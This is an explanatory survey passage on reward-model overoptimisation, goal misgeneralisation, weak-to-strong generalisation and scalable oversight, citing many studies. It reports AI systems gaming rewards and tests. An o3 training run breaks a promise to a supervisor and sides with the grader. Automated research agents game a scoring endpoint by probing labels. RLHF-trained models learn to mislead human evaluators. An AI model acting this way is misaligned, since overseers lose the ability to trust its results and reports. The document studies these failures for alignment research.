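Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Companies commonly train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then optimise a language model's answers against it. Tracking the answers' true quality during optimisation takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, optimised answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

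They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as the robot picks a route. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

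$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy favours answers $y$ that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-$n$, it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

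The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\beta$ makes the gold score start falling sooner. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from theory. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

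Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score began to fall later in optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's. Penalising the KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

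Independent normal errors can't make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. It also did not measure the gap between the gold model and real people, which would add more errors.

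### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence $K$ of the initial policy can improve on it by at most

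$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data has a short explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy can gain only by choosing well among the answers that somebody compared, and the best of $m$ normal draws grows no faster than $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

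With $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. The rule also implies that the distance it is sensible to optimise grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and optimising beyond that distance exploits the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while $\sqrt M$ and $M$ did much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The close fit is a little surprising, because a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones and the theory doesn't include this. It suggests that returns to data stay slow even when the proxy generalises, at least when another model supplies the labels.

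The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Another model, the verifier, checked each answer against a written list of criteria. Three stronger models checked the same answers but played no part in training. With a weak verifier, the training score climbed while the stronger models' score levelled off. Among the medical criteria the verifier newly credited, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

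The stronger models may also have biases, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it can't make them fall while the training score rises. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200.

A better verifier did not make up for what the checklist left out. When the three stronger models judged by the checklist, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the better verifier over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the checklist, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight in the checklists went to things an answer should contain, and training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant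 and less accurate. The people and programs that write checklists can leave out things that matter, much as the engineer never thought of lava.

Collecting new judgements as the policy changes adds reward data on the behaviour that optimisation has produced. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final score. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed that over-optimisation shrinks from round to round, although the improvement began to level off after three rounds. In the park, each round would need a person who can judge what the robot does on the moss.

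### Small error on the data, large loss afterwards

Engineers usually check a reward model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a good result on this test is compatible with a terrible policy, which they call an error-regret mismatch. The error is the average difference between the learned reward $\hat R$ and the true reward $R$ over the data distribution $D$, as a share of the true reward's range:

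$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\operatorname{range}R}\right]\le\epsilon$$

Regret is a policy's suboptimality on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

A mismatch is possible whenever some high-regret policy visits only state-action pairs whose total probability under $D$ is below $\epsilon$. A learned reward could match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, and give each of them the highest reward available anywhere. Its average error under $D$ would stay below $\epsilon$, because the data seldom include those pairs. The high-regret policy would then collect the maximum learned reward at every step, so no other policy could beat it, and an optimiser may return it.

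Suppose 0.5% of the data concern moss. A reward model could be perfect on every other surface, wrongly rate moss as the best surface in the park, and still have an average error of at most 0.5%. A robot optimising the reward from this model would drive to the moss and stay there.

In a large environment, it is hard to rule out every such policy by collecting data. If there are more than 1,000 bad policies and no two of them visit the same state-action pair, then under any data distribution, at least one policy visits only pairs whose total probability is below 0.1%. Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when the optimiser is penalised for departing from a reference policy.

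A small error does guarantee a small loss if the data cover everything. If every pair has a probability of at least $c$ under $D$, the error at any single pair is at most $\epsilon/c$ of the reward's range. The total discounted reward lost by optimising $\hat R$ is then at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{range}R}{c\,(1-\gamma)}$$

If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and $\gamma=0.95$, keeping the loss below one step's worth of the range requires an average error below one forty-millionth. For an off-support pair, $c$ is zero, so there is no guarantee even if the error on the data is zero. The bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) similarly depend on a coverage coefficient, which compares the actions a policy takes with those in the data, and become vacuous when it is infinite.

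The mismatch theorem shows that a bad reward model exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a case in which ordinary fitting can produce a bad reward model. Many comparisons determine one weight of the reward, but only one comparison gives evidence about another, and it has a 27% chance of pointing the wrong way. The expected loss from acting on the fitted reward stays above 0.1, no matter how many more comparisons are collected about the first weight.

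### A right reward and a wrong goal

In all these cases the agent pursues a reward that is wrong in places. An agent can also learn a different goal while training on a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An engineer can tell the two failures apart by scoring the agent's new behaviour with the reward it trained on. A robot that crosses moss because its reward model overrates moss gets a high score, while an agent that has misgeneralised gets a low one because its actions no longer depend on that reward after training.

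The classic example is an experiment with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end, often without collecting the coin.

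"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so playing more of those levels could not have distinguished between them. This is the same ambiguity as in the feasible reward set, except that here the experimenters had written the reward themselves and knew it was right. They didn't know which of the goals that fitted it the network had learned.

Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. An agent can therefore extrapolate as intended to places well outside its training data, although in these experiments the researchers knew which feature to vary.

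### Models that follow their grader

Reinforcement learning always involves a grader, some process that scores the agent's behaviour, so one goal that fits the training data is to do whatever the grader rewards. This goal leads to the intended behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and aims to measure it by changing those beliefs.

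Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If both copies tend to write in the style they associate with the grader, the model is siding with the grader over the users. The same method can test whether a model favours the grader or OpenAI's leadership, or users or leadership. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it often failed for a model trained to please users.

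They then tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

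| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounted for most of the difference. The result was similar when the task involved falsifying reports. The late model's good behaviour may therefore depend heavily on the belief that somebody is rewarding it. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to what its developers want. Their experiments, mostly on short programming tasks, change what a model believes about the grader but never put it in a situation that it believes nobody will grade.

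The upward trend comes from a single training run and may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji found no such effect. This counts against a universal trend, but Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the training failed to instil the beliefs.

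More varied training helped in CoinRun because it included levels where the coin and the end of the level were in different places, but it may encourage reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates its grader scores well in every environment, so it keeps succeeding as environments are added, while narrower habits stop working. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even when it is very rare at the start. Whether large models follow the same rule is still an open question, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

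## Experiments with weak supervisors and stronger models

Researchers cannot yet study people supervising a system that outperforms them at most things, so they use a small language model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the future system. They know the true answers, but they train the larger model only on the small model's labels and use the true answers to test it. When the larger model is more accurate than the small one, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalisation.

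Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the set-up, which OpenAI first released in 2023. It needs three models. The teacher is a small model fine-tuned on true labels. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, which is its pretraining.) The student is a large model fine-tuned on the teacher's labels for new examples. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on true labels, shows how well the student could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

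$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, a PGR of 50%.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher compares pairs of routes through the park and gets 20% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the correct label for any pair is still the more likely one. A student that learns the pattern in the labels and always picks the more likely label will be right every time.

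Now suppose the 20% are exactly the pairs that involve moss, and the teacher gets all of them wrong. A student that can recognise moss and fits the labels well will repeat every mistake. It will do better only if something makes the correct rule easier to learn than the correct rule with an exception for moss.

Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code has probably already learned during pretraining to represent whether the code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor's labels then only have to elicit that knowledge, and a few wrong labels may not matter.

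The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size.

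The third task was reward modelling, in which the student predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Further pretraining on the conversations, without the ratings, raised this figure by 10 to 20 percentage points. The task closest to learning what people want therefore gave the worst results of the three. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent "the answer people prefer" as clearly as they represent, say, sentiment.

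The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and they began to overfit the teachers' errors before finishing one pass through the training data. Larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging because a larger network could more easily have memorised the errors.

### From easy problems to hard ones

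In those experiments the teacher labels every example, often incorrectly. The drivers in the park, by contrast, judge grass and dirt well but have never judged moss. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, study a setting closer to the drivers', with reliable labels for easy tasks and none for hard ones.

Their main tasks are competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. They train a reward model on solutions to problems of levels 1 to 3, with each step labeled as correct or incorrect. The reward model then scores solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. They expect this to work because checking a solution is generally easier than finding one.

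One way to use the scores is weighted voting. A language model writes many solutions, and the answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins. This beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on the hard problems. The best system, with 34 billion parameters and 1,024 solutions per problem, correctly answered 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels. In programming, using a reward model trained only on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs also raised the share of interview-level problems solved, from 3.3% to 10.7%.

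Reinforcement learning against the reward model gave much smaller gains on hard problems. In the stronger of two sets of runs, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, which is about three more hard problems solved out of roughly 260. In one variant that also trained on the hard questions, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. Sun and colleagues also found that taking the highest-scoring solution did worse than weighted voting, and they suspect over-optimisation of the reward model.

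The voting results are good evidence that a learned evaluator can be useful on problems harder than those it was trained on. But the rules of algebra are the same in level 5 problems as in level 2 problems, so an evaluator can apply what it learned on the easier ones. Moss differs from grass in kind, not difficulty, so preferences learned on grass may not extend to moss in the same way.

### Training on one set of preferences and testing on another

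In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) run the weak-to-strong experiment on preferences. They train on one preference dataset and test on others that contain a different kind of question and were not used in training.

Three of the six datasets compare pairs of answers on helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback), and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The datasets differ considerably even within a group. The preferred answer averages 389 tokens (word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People chose the preferred answers in both of those datasets, while GPT-4 chose them in UltraFeedback.

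The teachers are small reward models from two families, Llama (1 billion parameters) and Qwen (1.7 billion). Each student is an 8-billion-parameter model from its teacher's family. The teacher learns from the true labels of half a dataset. It then gives a probability for each pair in the other half, and the student learns to match those probabilities.

Le and colleagues report three measures besides PGR. Write $A_w(S,E)$ for the teacher's accuracy after training on dataset $S$ and testing on $E$, and $A_m(S,E)$ for the student's. Then, for a different dataset $T$:

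$$\text{raw gain}=A_m(S,S)-A_w(S,S)$$
$$\text{transfer gain}=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T)$$
$$\text{net transfer}=\text{transfer gain}-\max(0,\,-\text{raw gain})$$

The last measure subtracts whatever the student lost on its home dataset. Results from SEAM, a method in which the large model writes reasons to help the teacher choose labels, show why this is useful. After training on HelpSteer3, a SEAM student beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but trailed it by 15.67 on HelpSteer3 itself, for a net transfer of −5.72.

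Some gains disappeared when the dataset changed. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.09 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. With the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, the student beat its teacher by 3.26 points on Anthropic Harmless but did 0.31 points worse than its teacher on RAIL. PGR can obscure this problem. One Qwen student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF because the ceiling there was only 0.08 points above the teacher, but the same student did worse than its teacher on Anthropic Harmless.

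These are among the worst cases. Students trained in the ordinary way still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers. But beating the teacher is a low bar if the teacher is hardly better than a coin toss, as the accuracies after training on HelpSteer3 show:

| Family and test dataset | Teacher | Ordinary student | Anchored student | Large model with HelpSteer3's true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
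| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 67.4% | 67.6% | 72.1% | 71.9% |

The last column may be the most important for the moss problem. A large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while the same model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 72.6%. This gap averaged 5.22 points across all the transfers. Learning from a weak teacher instead of true labels lowered ordinary students' scores by a further 1.15 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of dataset and would have occurred even with a perfect teacher.

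### Anchoring the student to its pretraining

The "anchored" students in the table use ANCHOR, the remedy that Le and colleagues propose. They suspect that fine-tuning pulls a model's internal representations towards the peculiarities of one dataset, so they add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_{\text{student}}-h_{\text{pretrained}}\rVert^2$$

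Here $h$ is the list of $d$ numbers that the network's last layer computes for each token. The penalty averages over the tokens in each answer, then sums over the two answers in a pair. A small weight, $\lambda=10^{-4}$, worked best of the three they tried. With a larger weight, the student stayed close to its pretraining and learned too little from the labels.

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three measures. Under transfer, it reduced the average drop caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. When choosing the best of four answers, anchored reward models were right 2.22 points more often than ordinary ones.

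However, the 5.22-point loss that occurs even with true labels remains. The clearest failure is the Qwen student transferred from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, which scored 2.6 points below its teacher. Changing the penalty weight or the layer didn't fix this. The large model trained on true labels also scored below the small teacher on this transfer, so the weak labels can't be the whole explanation.

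The datasets differ in their questions, answers and judges, so the experiment can't show which difference makes the rewards less accurate, or that drifting representations are the main cause. Le and colleagues also never train a language model against these rewards, which would push the model toward answers that the rewards score too highly.

The teachers in those experiments label the kind of data they learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teachers label unfamiliar data, as a driver would if she judged clips of moss. The student learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, and it usually gives the most to the most accurate one without being told which one that is. This should help when the teachers make different mistakes, but not much when they all make the same one, such as mistaking moss for grass.

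### What the labels bring out

Theoretical work from 2026 supports the idea that weak labels mostly point to things the student already knows. In Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the true reward is a sum of parts, each of which depends on one direction in the space of inputs:

$$r^*(x)=\sum_k r_k(\theta_k\cdot x)$$

Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed each direction $\theta_k$ to a small subspace with $s$ dimensions, without finding the direction itself, and that a small teacher specialised in one part of the reward has learned that part's direction almost exactly. They prove that training on the teacher's outputs turns many of the student's neurons towards the right direction. The number of examples required grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and hardly depends on the size of the full input space. Under further conditions, the directions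 for other tasks barely change.

The proof covers two-layer networks and guarantees accuracy only up to a level that depends on the teacher's error. It explains how a nearly correct teacher can easily bring out a feature, but not how a student could correct a teacher that is badly wrong. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds evidence from hundreds of language model checkpoints that the effect appears fairly abruptly as pretraining progresses. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves, under its assumptions, that training on weak labels, or on improved versions of them, leaves an error that an ideal method would avoid.

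If this account is right, whether a student model avoids moss depends on which feature the labels elicit. Suppose the drivers always steer round flower beds. Their judgements fit "avoid things that are slow to grow back" and "avoid things that somebody planted" equally well. A pretrained model may well represent both, but only the first applies to wild moss.

### Asking less of the weak model

Copying a weaker teacher can do harm. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition and trained it to match a smaller model that scored 51.3%. The student fell to about 50%. They then compared the small model before and after its own reinforcement learning, and rewarded the student for answers that this training had made more likely:

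$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)$$

The student's score rose to 63.1%. A weak model can therefore pass on a direction of improvement without passing on its limitations, although the direction here came from problems with checkable answers.

A weak model can also act as a critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment might only be that a condition is missing. On two years of competition problems, a critic that solved 40% of them by itself raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

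Some of that second gain probably comes from having another try. Even critiques that the researchers picked for having turned right answers into wrong ones raised the score to 68.3%, and the researchers did not test the strong model revising without a critique. On difficult science questions, however, bad critiques canceled the benefit. With 16 attempts, the share of questions with at least one right answer was 83.3% with bad critiques, 83.8% with no critique and 90.4% with ordinary critiques.

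Criticism suits amateurs because they can give it without knowing the correct answer. A driver, for example, can ask whether the moss will recover without knowing what the penalty for damaging it should be. But Jin and colleagues train the strong model only on critiques that lead to a correct revised answer, so somebody still has to know the correct answer.

### AI agents doing the research

Because PGR is a single number, researchers can automate the search for methods that raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this search to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for better ways to train a student model of 4 billion parameters to predict chat preferences, using a teacher of half a billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within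 five days, at a cost of about \$18,000.

One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, looks inside the student for a direction that consistently separates better answers from worse ones, whichever comes first. It uses the teacher's labels to decide which end means "better", and then to choose training examples. This fits the theory that weak labels work mainly as pointers to what the student already knows.

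The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the score of 0.97 partly reflects optimisation against the test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the true label. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

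A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), deliberately used problems with public benchmarks, such as deception and flattery, so that an objective test rather than a fallible person decides whether a fix works. Agents can't improve a score in this way for situations no human demonstrator reached until someone finds a way to evaluate behaviour without withheld answers.

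### How far the analogy goes

A strong student model may learn to imitate a person's errors more easily than a small model's. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs and a shared misconception makes them wrong about 100. A student that predicts what people will say can fit all 1,000 labels, while one that reports the truth fits 900. A model pretrained on human writing has had plenty of practice at predicting what people say, so it may easily learn to do that instead of reporting the truth. It has had no such practice with a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues themselves warn that this difference may make today's results too optimistic.

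They also worry that the pretraining text contained the answers to their test questions, or something close to them. To check, they used an older image classifier to teach models pretrained on unlabelled images. These models recovered roughly 40 to 60% of the gap, so the effect doesn't require having read the answers. This is reassuring for object recognition, where a correct label exists even if no one has supplied it.

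A preference about something new may have no true label to check it against. Suppose a driver prefers the clip in which the robot goes round the moss, but a student trained on her judgements gives the crossing a higher score. That score may correct a mistake of hers, such as misjudging how quickly moss recovers, or it may conflict with something she cares about. In an experiment the withheld labels would show which, but here her own answer is the nearest thing to a true label.

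The same doubt applies to the preference datasets. Their "true" labels are the choices of particular people, or of GPT-4, and the people who judged different datasets may have wanted different things. Some of the 5.22 points that Le and colleagues attribute to the change of dataset could come from these differences in preference. To remove that part, a student model would have to stop representing the preferences of the people who trained it.

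## Judging behaviour that people cannot grade

Suppose an engineer shows the drivers a video of the robot's trip beyond the bank. They see it roll over something green and arrive safely on the other side. Whether they should approve depends on facts the video doesn't show, such as whether the moss will recover, and on how much they would mind if it didn't.

Approval based on a video can be misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models trained to win people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models no better at programming or at answering questions about long texts. But evaluators, who had 3 to 10 minutes per answer, accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, by 18 percentage points on programming and 24 on the questions about long texts.

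### Checking a fact and checking a preference

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis established that the theorem is true, but not whether mathematicians would want the next month of computing spent on a readable version of the proof or on another conjecture.

Formal methods can still help decide whether the robot should cross the moss. A program can prove that the robot should cross if the penalty is 3 per metre and go round if it is 40, but somebody has to supply the penalty.

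Settling the facts is still worthwhile, because people who disagree about the robot's route may disagree only about how fast moss grows.

### Finding contradictions without an answer key

Sometimes we can show that a judge is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. If neither side can still castle, every legal move in a position has a counterpart in the position's left-right mirror image, so White's chance of winning must be the same in both.

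If a chess program gives White a 70% chance of winning on one board and 40% on its mirror image, even a beginner can see that the two figures conflict, and at least one must be wrong by 15 points or more. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found equivalent boards that the program judged in opposite ways, and they found similar faults in tasks without formal rules. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse again, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal history.

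A contradiction between judgements sets a minimum on their error, but the absence of contradictions doesn't limit how large the error could be. A chess program that gave White a 50% chance in every position would pass the mirror test, as would one that always reported Black's chances as White's. The reversed reward functions that Mindermann and Armstrong described would also pass a consistency check, because reversing every preference creates no contradictions. Similarly, a reward function could set the penalty for moss at either 3 or 40 without contradicting itself.

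Checking preferences for consistency also requires deciding what counts as a contradiction. In chess, the rules guarantee that the two boards are equivalent. Preferences come with no such guarantee, even for a rule as plausible as 10 metres of driving on moss being twice as bad as 5. A driver who worries about fragile plants may think that the first pass along a track does nearly all the damage, so driving the same 5 metres twice is hardly worse than driving them once. An engineer who enforced the doubling rule would be changing the driver's preference rather than correcting a mistake by the robot. Consistency checks are therefore good at catching faults in a learned reward, provided that somebody has already settled which differences people care about.

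### Helping a person to judge

The other approach is to improve the human judge. Assisted evaluation gives a person an AI system that finds evidence, points out flaws or breaks a long task into parts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and the relevant evidence. This suggests that the drivers would do better with photographs of old wheel tracks in moss than with a message that the crossing was fine.

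Debate sets two AI systems to argue opposite sides in front of a person. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that honest arguments win even when the judge could not have thought of them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this by asking people questions about stories they were not allowed to read, while the debaters could read and quote them. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

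Judges in that experiment had no stake in the answer, whereas Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19 to judge factual claims about it. Some questioned two AI advisers who took opposite sides, and others questioned a single adviser. Judgements were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics, so debate helped less when prior beliefs were a bigger obstacle to accurate judgement. Overall accuracy was still only around 70%.

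Whether such methods keep working as the gap in ability widens is less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues treated oversight as a contest between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent, and measured how each side's results depend on general ability. From these measurements they estimated how often a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger system, would succeed against one that starts 400 rating points ahead. (In chess, a player with that lead scores about 91%.)

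| Contest | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated war games | 9.4% |

Debate comes out well ahead of the rest, but at odds close to a coin toss nobody would rely on it alone.

One known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many steps that its opponent is sure one of them is wrong but can't find which. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that one system divide the claim into parts and the other only estimate how probable each part is. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computation than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

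All the experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count successes. A debate could settle whether the moss takes 2 years or 40 to recover, which may be all a driver needs to make up her mind. But if two systems argue over whether she should care, a debater trained to win could succeed by changing her preference instead of informing it, and researchers would have no answer key to check for this.

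### Teaching first and asking afterwards

A person who can't judge something today may be able to after some lessons. One example involves AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts that people might not have. Each concept was a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished, for example, positions in which AlphaZero chose one plan over a slightly worse one. The researchers kept concepts that were characteristic of AlphaZero's games rather than human games, and that a second network could learn from a few examples.

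Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, it is striking that players this strong could learn anything from a few positions and a list of moves, with no explanation.

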